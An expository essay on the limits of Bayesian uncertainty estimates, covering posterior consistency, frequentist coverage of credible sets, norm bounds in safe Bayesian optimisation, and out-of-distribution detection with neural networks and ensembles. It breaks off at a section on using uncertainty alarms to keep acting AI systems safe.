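Conformal methods keep their stated false-alarm rate even if the underlying model is wrong. A Bayesian posterior has no such guarantee, but supporters of flexible models can argue that it doesn't need one near the data. The prior may determine the posterior far from the data, but it should matter little where data are plentiful, and a family that can represent almost any function should include one close to the true function. If this is right, the posterior should concentrate near the true function, and its 95% intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

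### When a posterior converges to the truth

A posterior is consistent at a given truth if, as data accumulate, its probability concentrates in every neighbourhood of that truth, however small. For a coin, this happens whenever the prior gives positive probability to every interval around its true chance of heads.

In 1948 Joseph Doob proved a theorem that covers far larger families. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that different hypotheses imply different distributions. (The hypotheses and the data must also belong to reasonably well-behaved spaces, which they do in practice.) The posterior is then consistent whichever hypothesis is true, except possibly for hypotheses in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

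That exceptional set has probability zero under the prior, but it can be large by any other standard. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on a coin being fair satisfies Doob's theorem, because all biased coins together have prior probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, recall that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can fail even if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. In 1963 Freedman had constructed such a prior on distributions over the whole numbers, and its posterior converged to the wrong distribution.

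Lorraine Schwartz found conditions in 1965 that guarantee consistency at a particular truth. Suppose the observations are independent with density f₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

K(f₀, f) = ∫ f₀(x) log [f₀(x) / f(x)] dx

is the average amount by which f₀ beats f in log-likelihood per observation. Schwartz requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of densities with K(f₀, f) < ε, for every ε > 0. She also requires that statistical tests can tell f₀ from all the densities outside the chosen neighbourhood, with error rates that shrink to zero for all of them at once. The posterior probability of the neighbourhood then tends to 1.

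After 1,000 observations, a hypothesis with a divergence of 0.05 typically has a likelihood e⁻⁵⁰ times that of the truth. For any fixed exponential rate, the condition on the prior ensures that the likelihood of some hypotheses, relative to that of the truth, shrinks more slowly than that rate. The condition on the tests ensures that the combined likelihood of the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood shrinks at a fixed exponential rate, so their posterior probability goes to zero.

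### A plausible prior that converges to the wrong answer

Bayesians could object that nobody would use the prior in Freedman's example, so Diaconis and Freedman analysed one that a statistician had proposed for the ordinary problem of estimating a quantity θ from noisy measurements. Each measurement is Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent with an unknown distribution, symmetric about zero. The prior for θ is a standard Gaussian. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetrised Dirichlet process centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

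They proved that for some smooth, symmetric error densities with bounded range and their highest peak at zero, the Bayes estimate does not converge to θ. In large samples it is close to θ + γ about half the time and to θ − γ the other half, where γ is a fixed positive number. The average of the measurements does converge to θ.

This happens because the posterior for θ behaves almost as if the errors were Cauchy, giving each candidate t a weight close to the product of 1/[1 + (Xᵢ − t)²] over the data. Suppose that θ = 0 and that the errors cluster tightly around 2 and −2, half in each cluster. The weight at t = 1.73 or −1.73 is then larger than the weight at 0 by a factor of 1.25 per observation, or about five billion after 100 observations.

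If 51 of the 100 errors fall near 2, the posterior also favours 1.73 over −1.73 by nearly 200 to 1. It is then both confident and wrong. (The densities in the theorem also have a peak at zero, but the two side peaks cause the same trouble.)

This can happen in an infinite-dimensional family because two distributions can be close in one sense and far apart in another. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete. A draw can match a smooth true distribution's probabilities on any finite list of intervals as closely as we like, so the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood defined by those probabilities. But every draw's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is infinite, so Schwartz's condition fails. In a smooth family with finitely many parameters, nearby parameter values give nearly the same likelihood, so this gap doesn't arise.

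Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate is still consistent if the error density rises to a single peak and then falls. They also propose a check that needs no theorem, which is to generate imaginary data from a truth that seems possible, compute the posterior, and see whether it is acceptable. More generally, they advise against the "mechanical use of Bayesian nonparametric techniques", because in high-dimensional problems the prior can outweigh any amount of data.

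Even where consistency holds, it usually concerns the error averaged over the input distribution. The average squared error can be 0.0001 even if the error is 10 in a region that receives one input in a million. Consistency of this kind doesn't limit the error outside the distribution's support.

### Why convergence doesn't guarantee coverage

In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, Bayesian and frequentist intervals agree in large samples, a result called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For example, suppose we estimate a mean of 1 from 100 measurements with variance 1, using a standard Gaussian prior. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero by about 0.01, which is small compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.0995, and the 95% credible interval contains the true mean 95.0% of the time.

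*An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (Cox, 1993) showed that this agreement can fail for an unknown function. The data are noisy values of the function at n evenly spaced inputs, with independent errors of mean zero and constant variance. The prior is Gaussian, and its functions are smooth because they solve a high-order stochastic differential equation. Cox considered regions that contain every function within some overall distance of the posterior mean. For almost every function drawn from the prior, the coverage of a 95% region falls below any chosen level at infinitely many sample sizes. Cox had hoped to prove the opposite, and in an earlier technical report, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression* (1986), called that hope "false in about the worst possible way".

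Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, gives a simpler version. Write the function as a sum of waves with coefficients β₁, β₂, and so on, whose squares have a finite sum. The data and prior are

Yᵢ = βᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, 1/n)

βᵢ ~ N(0, τᵢ²), with τᵢ² ≈ A / i^α and α > 1

where all the variables are independent. Setting τᵢ² = 1/i² corresponds to using Brownian motion as the prior, so this is a Gaussian process model in other notation. The credible region is a ball around the posterior mean, with distance measured by the sum of squared differences between coefficients.

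Freedman proved that the posterior mean converges to the truth for every allowed sequence of coefficients. Coverage is harder because the posterior mean shrinks each Yᵢ towards zero, which creates a bias. With finitely many coefficients, this bias soon becomes negligible. With infinitely many, some coefficients always have a prior variance similar to the noise variance, such as the 100th when n = 10,000 and the 1,000th when n is a million. The posterior mean of these coefficients is about half the observed value, however large n is.

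For functions drawn from the prior, the problem is less serious than the limit theorem suggests. With τᵢ² = 1/i² and large n, Freedman's formulas imply coverage of 96% when the squared bias has its average value, 92% when it is one standard deviation above average and 84% when it is two above. Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%. At any given large n, fewer than two functions in a million have coverage below 50%. Almost every function has very low coverage at some sample size, but for most functions that size is larger than any real dataset.

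A kernel that is too smooth for the true function causes much more damage. If the prior stays the same but the true coefficients are i^(−3/4), they shrink more slowly than is typical under the prior. At n = 10,000 the 95% ball has a radius of 0.13, while the posterior mean is typically about 0.42 from the truth. At n = 1,000,000 the radius is 0.04 and the distance is 0.23. The estimate converges, but coverage is practically zero throughout because the radius shrinks faster than the error. Freedman showed that there are true functions with this problem arbitrarily close to every function.

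Freedman found that, if the prior variances fall exponentially, the Bayesian and frequentist distributions of the error agree in large samples for most functions drawn from the prior. They also agree for any fixed number of coefficients, so an interval for one broad feature of the function can be accurate even when the region for the whole function isn't.

### Letting the data choose the smoothness

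The obvious remedy is to estimate the smoothness, as people do when they fit a Gaussian process's length scale by marginal likelihood. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, worked out which truths this protects. Their observations are

Xᵢ = κᵢθᵢ + Zᵢ / √n

where the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians and the known factors κᵢ shrink in proportion to i^(−p), up to constant factors, for some p ≥ 0. The prior makes the θᵢ independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance i^(−1−2α). The smoothness α is the value between 0 and a fixed limit that maximises the marginal likelihood. They assume that θ₁ = 0, because the data on that coefficient don't affect the choice of α. They then take the ball that holds 95% of the posterior and multiply its radius by a constant L.

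The ball covers truths with what they call a polished tail. For fixed constants L₀, N₀ and ρ ≥ 2, this means that for every N ≥ N₀,

sum of θᵢ² over all i ≥ N ≤ L₀ × (sum of θᵢ² from i = N to ρN)

The detail that is too fine for the data to reveal yet must not be much larger than the finest detail they can reveal. A single L then makes the coverage tend to 1 for all truths that meet this condition at once.

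Szabó and colleagues construct other true functions, with long runs of zero coefficients, for which the coverage tends to zero along a sequence of sample sizes. When the data are informative only about coefficients up to the end of such a run, the function looks smoother than it is, so the marginal likelihood favours a high α and the ball becomes too small.

One of their simulations used a function with a ripple at the 50th coefficient, after a long run of zeros. The measurement process weakened the ripple to a signal of 0.013. With n = 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032 and hides the ripple. With n = 60,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.004 and the ripple is visible. At some of the sample sizes they tried, the posterior mean was far from the truth and the credible set was very narrow.

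They call these functions "inconvenient truths" and argue that such functions are rare, partly because every prior in their family gives them probability zero. That reason is circular if you doubt the prior. A better defence is that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can produce regions that are both valid for functions of every smoothness and as small as possible for each. A prior rougher than the truth usually gives good coverage, but it makes the estimate worse, and choosing it requires knowing how smooth the truth is.

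In *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, one of five discussions published with the paper, Nickl (2015) objected that users have no way to choose L, and that the enlarged ball is designed for 100% coverage rather than 95%. Regions of a different shape, which allow more error in the fine detail, can have exactly 95% coverage in the limit. Nickl also noted that valid regions exist under weaker conditions than a polished tail.

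In their *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015), Szabó and colleagues doubted that the other shapes solve the problem, because the construction avoids the bias instead of dealing with it. Two discussants, Ghosal and Rousseau, had asked whether putting a prior on α would give similar results to using a single fitted value. It does. The resulting regions also cover the polished-tail truths and can also fail on others. Szabó and colleagues also accepted that whether a truth is well behaved depends on the modeller's choice of wave basis.

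A ball bounds only the overall error, not the error at each input, and this limitation matters for safety. On an interval of length 1, a squared distance of 0.01 allows the function to be wrong by 1 on a hundredth of the interval. Nickl reproduces a plot in which the true curve leaves the shaded region in places, even though the ball contains the curve.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers who tune a controller on a real robot need error bars that are right at every setting they try. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts at a setting they know to be safe and tries another only if the lower end of that setting's error bar is above a safety threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, such an algorithm never makes an unsafe trial.

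The proof doesn't assume that the function was drawn from the Gaussian process. An adversary may choose it, provided that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that the function's norm is at most a known number B. For a function built from copies of the kernel, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is defined by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

It measures how large and how wiggly the function is by the kernel's standards. Without noise, the guarantee comes from a simple inequality:

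|f(x) − posterior mean| ≤ B × posterior standard deviation

Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1, values below 0 are unsafe, and the only measurement so far is f(0) = 1. The table shows how far from 0 the algorithm would go under different bounds, and how low the function could be there if its true norm were 5.

| Assumed bound B | Farthest setting accepted as safe | Lowest possible value there |
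|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | −1.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

A bound that is too low allows dangerous trials, but one that is too high may stop the search. If the controller's settings are 0.25 apart, an algorithm with the correct bound of 5 can't leave its starting point.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that users currently have no way to derive a valid norm bound, B, from what they know about a machine. One of its experiments permitted a failure rate of 1% (δ = 0.01) and used an incorrect B of 2.5. The follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), reports that invalid bounds led to "significant safety violations" in these experiments. The failure rate is therefore guaranteed to stay within 1% only if B is valid. Users can't run trials to tune B beforehand either, because even the first trial has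 to be safe.

It is easy to see why engineering knowledge doesn't help. Under the kernel in the table, a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and width 1 has a norm of 1. At a width of 0.80 the norm is 1.10, at 0.71 it is 2.36, and at 0.70 it is infinite. No engineer could tell the last two bumps apart, yet for the narrower one no value of B is valid. (Almost every function drawn from the Gaussian process itself also has infinite norm, so this guarantee and the purely Bayesian one apply to different functions.)

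One response is to estimate the norm as the data come in, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. It also treats the norm as a local quantity, so that the algorithm can explore more freely where the function is smooth. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, add statistical guarantees for the estimate and a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. They report better performance and safety than existing methods on physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright.

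I think this is better than a guess, but it still requires an assumption. A function can always have a narrow spike between the measured settings, so measurements alone can't put an upper limit on its norm.

The 2025 follow-up recommends an algorithm called LosBO, which uses a limit on how steeply the function can change, rather than the Gaussian process's error bars, to decide what is safe. If the measured value at 0 is 1 and the slope is never more than 2, every setting within 0.5 is safe. The slope limit could be wrong too, but an engineer can sometimes work one out from the physics of the machine.

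### Scoring the averaged prediction

A different kind of misspecification arises when no single function with constant Gaussian noise describes the data, even approximately. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, October 2026) shows how an ordinary Gaussian process behaves in this case and proposes a different way of computing the posterior.

In tests where a block of neighbouring measurements was corrupted, the Gaussian process followed the outliers closely and became more overconfident as the dataset grew. When the noise was larger in some regions than in others, it raised its noise estimate everywhere. When the outputs split into two branches, it predicted values between the branches, where there were few data.

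Suppose half the outputs at every input are near 1 and half are near −1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. A model whose prior strongly favours nearly constant functions will estimate the function as about 0 and the noise standard deviation as about 1. After 400 measurements, its 95% interval for the function runs from −0.1 to 0.1, which contains almost no measurements.

The posterior narrows like this because of how Bayes' rule treats the hypotheses. For any distribution Q over functions, Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the Q that minimises

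−Σ E_Q[log p(yᵢ | f)] + KL(Q, prior)

where KL(Q, prior) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. Each function has to explain all the data by itself, so with enough data Q concentrates on the single best one. Lau and colleagues move the logarithm outside the average:

−Σ log E_Q[p(yᵢ | f)] + KL(Q, prior)

The functions now only have to explain the data together. In the example, Q can give half its weight to a function near 1 and half to one near −1. This would give new outputs an average negative log density of −0.19 (lower is better), compared with 1.42 for the compromise.

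The gains on real data were smaller but consistent. For traffic on the San Jose freeways, the score improved from 1.13 to 1.00 with 200 training sensors and from 1.11 to 0.89 with 275. The two methods' average predictions were almost identical, so nearly all the improvement came from the uncertainty estimates. The ordinary model's error bars had been almost the same width across most of the network. On a dataset of 45,730 proteins, the score improved from 1.06 to 0.64. There was no difference on two of the 16 standard regression datasets, where Lau and colleagues found that the ordinary model was already reasonably well specified.

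The new posterior has no simple formula, so sampling from it takes more computation. Users must also set aside some data to estimate the noise, because fitting the noise and Q to the same data would drive the noise estimate to zero. Lau and colleagues prefer the ordinary Gaussian process if the original model is correct. A user who only wants correct average coverage on familiar inputs could get it by conformally calibrating either model.

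Under the new method, disagreement among the functions no longer means that data are lacking. This makes unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise, a problem that a score on familiar data doesn't measure. In the two-branch example, the mutual information between output and function stays at about one bit at familiar inputs, however many data points are added, so a detector that uses epistemic uncertainty would keep flagging those inputs. Beyond the training inputs, the method still extends each function according to the original kernel, so a kernel that is overconfident there remains overconfident.

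## What happens with neural networks and high-dimensional inputs

In the examples where a Gaussian process's error bars widened sensibly away from the data, the inputs had only one or two coordinates. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values. With so many coordinates, the distances between inputs can become nearly equal, which leaves a kernel that relies on them little basis for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. People therefore usually put a neural network between the image and the uncertainty estimate. The network can make distances more informative, but it can also extrapolate confidently or discard the differences that make an input unfamiliar.

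### Distances lose their contrast

Suppose each input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The squared distance between two such inputs is a sum of d terms, each with mean 2 and variance 8. For large d, the distance is therefore close to √(2d), and its standard deviation stays at about 1 as d grows. The standard deviation is 76% of the mean distance with one coordinate, 16% with 20, and 1.3% with 3,072.

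A squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 then has a value near zero for any two of these inputs, so every new input gets the prior variance, whether or not it resembles the training data. Raising the length scale to √d, about 55, gives almost every pair of inputs a kernel value near e⁻¹, or 0.37. With this longer length scale, 1,000 noise-free training inputs and a prior standard deviation of 1, the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of about 0.75 at a new input that resembles the training data.

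Inputs unlike the training data can get much smaller error bars. For an input with half the contrast (the same mean, but half the standard deviation in each coordinate), the model's standard deviation is about 0.43. For a uniform grey image it is 0.04, so the model is most certain about an image that looks like none of its training data. Low-contrast images lie closer to the training images than the training images lie to one another. The same geometry helped give the house numbers their high densities.

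Distances between real images vary more than this, because neighbouring pixels vary together, so the images have far fewer independent directions of variation than pixels. Even so, D'Angelo and Henning found no length scale that worked for handwritten digits.

### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If we keep increasing one coordinate of an input, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and as the gap between the largest logit and the others grows, the softmax function gives one class a probability close to 1.

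Suppose a network classifies animals as cats or dogs from their measurements, and that beyond a certain weight, each extra kilogram raises the dog logit by 0.2 relative to the cat logit. Five kilograms above the weight at which the logits are equal, the network gives a 73% probability of dog. At 25 kilograms above that weight it gives 99.3%, and at 50 kilograms above, 99.995%. A horse is much heavier still, so the network would classify it as a dog with near-certainty.

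Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers generally behave like this when an input is scaled up. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) restates the theorem for the case where a single coordinate grows. It assumes that, in the outermost region, every logit depends on that coordinate and no two logits change at the same rate.

### Two Bayesian repairs

In 2020 Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig showed that a Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights is enough to limit this confidence. In the example, the rate of 0.2 per kilogram then becomes uncertain, say with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a very heavy animal, each plausible rate gives a nearly certain answer, "dog" if the rate is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The average probability of "dog" therefore approaches the probability that the rate is positive, which is 97.7%.

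This limit can be high, and more data usually raises it. Four times as many training examples would roughly halve the standard deviation of the rate and raise the limit to 99.997%.

In 2021, the same researchers added infinitely many ReLU features to the network. Together these features act as a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The average gap between the logits grows only in proportion to distance, so the uncertainty eventually becomes much larger than the gap. The table shows the probability of "dog" if the extra variance is 0.01x³ at x kilograms past the point where the logits are equal.

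| Kilograms past that point | One network | Bayesian last layer | With infinitely many extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 84% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 98% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 98% | 53% |

The prior adds variance that grows with distance from a chosen centre, rather than from the nearest training point. This is reasonable if the goal is caution about extreme inputs. But if the training data form two clusters on either side of the centre, the gap between them gets the least extra uncertainty.

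### Ensembles level off

Ensembles of neural networks, also called deep ensembles, are the most common substitute for a posterior. Ulmer and Cinà proved that an ensemble's uncertainty stops changing as one coordinate of the input grows. The result holds for four measures of uncertainty: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information. It also applies to dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off.

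Suppose that, for a very heavy animal, nine networks in an ensemble of ten assign 100% probability to "dog" and the tenth assigns 100% to "cat". The ensemble gives a 90% probability of "dog" and a mutual information of 0.47 bits, and both figures stay the same however heavy the animal gets. If all ten networks assign 100% to "dog", the mutual information is zero.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. I think the theorem alone shows something weaker, because a constant uncertainty of 0.47 bits would still flag an unfamiliar input if the uncertainty on familiar inputs rarely exceeds 0.1 bits. But the constant depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate. In tests on two interlocking half-moons of points, single networks, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended regions of constant certainty. An ensemble trained to be more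 diverse had fewer.

These limits matter less for images, because pixel values have a maximum. They apply more directly to tables of measurements, where a clerk might enter a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. The theorem doesn't cover discrete inputs such as words.

### Features that discard the difference

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives different inputs almost the same features. If a network learned to separate cats from dogs by weight alone, a four-kilogram rabbit would have the same features as a four-kilogram cat. A Gaussian process using those features would assign both animals the same variance, whatever its kernel. The three-class network that could barely separate unfamiliar dogs from familiar cats had this problem.

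Deep kernel learning makes collapse more likely. It applies a kernel to learned features, k(f(x), f(x′)), and trains the network f by maximising the marginal likelihood. The determinant term in the marginal likelihood protected against overfitting earlier, when the kernel had only a few parameters, but a network has millions.

If the signal and noise variances scale together, then at the scale that maximises the marginal likelihood, **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y** equals n, where K now includes the noise. The data-fit term is then −n/2 for every network, so the log marginal likelihood differs between networks only through the determinant of K. A network can reduce the determinant by mapping training inputs, such as two pictures of cats, to nearly the same point in feature space. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², so raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 increases the determinant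 term, −½ log |K|, by 1.96.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk showed in 2021 that the resulting overfitting can be worse than in an ordinary, non-Bayesian network. An input unlike the training data gets a small error bar if it falls in one of these tight clusters.

Jeremiah Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020 called SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances. Those layers come in residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1, then

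(1 − c) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

The network therefore can't map two different inputs to the same point. However, the guarantee on distances weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold.

Preserving distances also has a drawback. A useful network should ignore differences in lighting, and strictly preserving distances would bring back the pixel distances that failed on digits. Ideal features would discard only differences that never matter, but the training data can't show which differences will matter for inputs nobody has seen.

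### Near-exact sampling and corrupted images

D'Angelo and Henning sampled nearly exact posteriors for two-dimensional problems. Izmailov and colleagues did so for modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using the whole training set at every step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and spreading the computation over hundreds of specialised AI chips. The resulting Bayesian average was less accurate on corrupted test images than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

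*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) traces this to linear dependencies among the training inputs. The simplest case is a dead pixel, such as a corner pixel that is black in every training image. The weights attached to it don't affect predictions on the training images, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes these weights to zero.

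Suppose that a test image has noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each of 400 dead pixels, and that the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. A unit in the first layer then receives a random contribution with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 0.5 × √400 = 1. In a linear model, these contributions would average to zero over the posterior. But a ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so a unit whose input would be 0 without the noise has an average output of 0.40.

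Dead pixels are one example, and two sensors that always agree in training are another. The data determine the sum of the sensors' weights but not the difference, and the predictions become erratic when one sensor fails. The paper reports poor results on corrupted images, changes of domain and spurious correlations.

Its remedy is a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This improves accuracy, but it probably makes unusual inputs harder to detect. In Young's linear model, the epistemic variance at a new input came entirely from these undetermined directions, so reducing the prior variance there reduces it by the same factor. The old prior made the networks disagree about corrupted images, which made their average prediction less accurate but could have been used to flag the images as unusual. The choice of prior depends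 on whether the user wants correct answers on such images or wants to know that they are unusual.

### When more data weakens the warning

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the weakness of a Bayesian last layer. They took features from a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over the layer's weights with a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting values. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a network with no posterior.

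They take this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty measures the wrong thing. But a linear layer on fixed features is a parametric model. With 512 features and three classes, it has about 1,500 weights, and enough images will determine nearly all of them. A Gaussian process whose kernel fades with distance would avoid this problem, as long as the foreign images don't have the same features as airplanes, dogs and trucks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against parametric last-layer methods, but weaker evidence against nonparametric methods.

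Toure and Stephens (2026) describe a related problem in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty about the same. When they trained an entire Bayesian neural network on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty changed by less than 0.05% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. With a Bayesian last layer on a frozen, pretrained network, it changed by between 0.7% and 2%. The two networks also had different architectures, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

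### Small training sets

The best recent results for Bayesian networks come from tests with little training data. Raina and Schmah trained small networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on images of clothing, characters from other alphabets, and letters in various typefaces. For everyday objects, they used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a larger network, with a prior centred on weights pretrained on ImageNet. They computed each Bayesian score by averaging over 500 samples from an approximate posterior.

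The table gives averages over four foreign sets, with the Bayesian network first and the ordinary one second. The entropy score is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The last column uses the tested score that did best for each kind of network.

| Training images | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, entropy score (%) | AUROC, best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 92.6 / 84.2 | 85.8 / 46.8 | 90.4 / 86.0 |
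| 1,000 digits | 95.2 / 88.3 | 91.8 / 73.3 | 93.8 / 87.0 |
| 5,000 digits | 97.9 / 97.0 | 95.6 / 79.4 | 96.4 / 94.0 |
| 5,000 objects | 88.0 / 86.1 | 91.2 / 90.5 | 92.6 / 90.7 |

With 500 digits, the Bayesian network is also a much better classifier, which could account for some of its advantage. With 5,000 digits the accuracies are nearly equal, but the Bayesian entropy score is still 16 points ahead, so accuracy can't explain the whole lead. Most of that lead disappears if the ordinary network uses a distance between logits instead of entropy. A user who only wants a detector could therefore get much of the benefit without a posterior.

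The gains on images of everyday objects were small. Mutual information did very badly, with an average AUROC of 68.7%, against 91.2% for total entropy. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior, because mutual information worked well on digits with a prior that mixed two Gaussians. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differed in their images, networks and pretraining.

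The digit experiments didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. Fitting the posterior used a tenth of the normal penalty for departing from the prior, so the data counted for more. The results support averaging over many plausible networks, but they don't show that the exact posterior would do as well.

### The comparison of November 2026

The broadest current comparison comes from Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty. They tested 23 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with three training runs for each. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, first for foreign images that resemble the training data (near) and then for those that differ more from it (far).

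| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7 / 77.9 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8 / 80.3 | 87.4 / 91.9 |
| Bayesian network, independent Gaussian weights | 74.8 / 77.8 | 82.8 / 83.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5 / 82.1 | 86.8 / 90.1 |
| SNGP | 75.2 / 76.7 | 84.7 / 88.4 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 78.3 / 82.0 | 90.1 / 92.8 |
| The same ensemble, credal measure | 80.0 / 82.8 | 91.8 / 95.2 |

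The ensemble beat the single network on every test, though by only 0.6 points on images similar to ImageNet's. Training on ImageNet took about 25 hours for the ensemble and three for the single network. All ten members of the ImageNet ensemble started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made them too similar.

Temperature scaling does surprisingly well for a method that only divides all the logits by one number, chosen to make the probabilities match the observed accuracy. It cannot represent uncertainty about the model, but it did slightly better than the ensemble on near ImageNet images.

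The Bayesian network and SNGP both did worse than the single network on all four tests. This comparison shows that neither method reliably improves detection at the settings people use in practice, but it doesn't refute the idea behind either one. The Bayesian network treated its weights as independent, which is a crude approximation. For SNGP, Hofman and colleagues set the limit on each layer's stretching at 6, but the guarantee against collapse requires a value below 1.

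One kind of ensemble reduces computation by sharing all the layers except the last. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing. This is probably because training a linear layer on fixed features leads to almost the same solution from any starting point, so the ten layers' predictions differed little.

The results also depend on the measure of disagreement. The credal measure takes the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns to each class, then computes the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of all distributions within those ranges. It improved all four results without further training. A measure that counts disagreement only when members rank different classes first did much worse. On CIFAR-100 images, it reduced the CIFAR-10 ensemble's AUROC from 90.1% to 79.9%, because the members usually ranked the same class first even for images unlike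 the training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) found that mutual information was the best of three epistemic uncertainty measures for this task, but it performed poorly on everyday objects. This contrast suggests that a good measure can't make up for a posterior whose samples differ in the wrong ways.

These results are consistent with those from small training sets. With 500 digits, many different networks fit the data, and averaging their predictions corrects confident mistakes that a single network would make. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and training can start from a good pretrained network, so the networks in an ensemble differ less in their predictions. Extra effort then seems better directed at the features than at ensembling. In Linderman and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the relative Mahalanobis score gained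 4.2 points on near images and 6.3 on far ones over the softmax score of the same network. The ensemble here gained 0.6 and 4.1 over a single network, although the two studies used different networks.

### Hospital records and text

Bayesian neural networks can miss unfamiliar inputs even when the inputs have fewer coordinates than images. Toure and Stephens trained one to predict deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements, then tested whether it recognised newborns as unfamiliar. They scored each patient by mutual information, which measures how much the network's samples disagree. The AUROC was 80.2%, so if a newborn was paired with an ordinary patient at random, the newborn got the lower score about one time in five. The network gave newborns a very low probability of dying, which left little room for its samples to disagree.

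For text, Li and colleagues tested a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. Scores based on its logits classified about 95% of sentence pairs from image captions as familiar, the same rate as for the training distribution. The task was the same, so many of these pairs may have been harmless, like the cartoon cat. But the scores also classified as familiar 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset, which involved a different task.

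Models that write free text need another measure, because they don't choose from a fixed list of classes. Semantic entropy, which Hofman and colleagues include in their package, samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers place a bridge in a blurred photograph in Kyoto and three place it at Lake Como, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten name Lake Como, the entropy is zero, even though the bridge is in Kyoto.

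## Whether uncertainty can keep an acting AI system safe

An alarm about an unfamiliar input improves safety only if it leads to a useful response. For a system that acts, such as a robot or a language model that operates software, the usual proposal is to stop and ask a person. This works only if the alarm comes before the mistake and alarms are rare enough for people to answer them. A more ambitious proposal uses Bayesian uncertainty to put an upper limit on the chance that an action causes harm.

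### Noticing that the training data leave a question open

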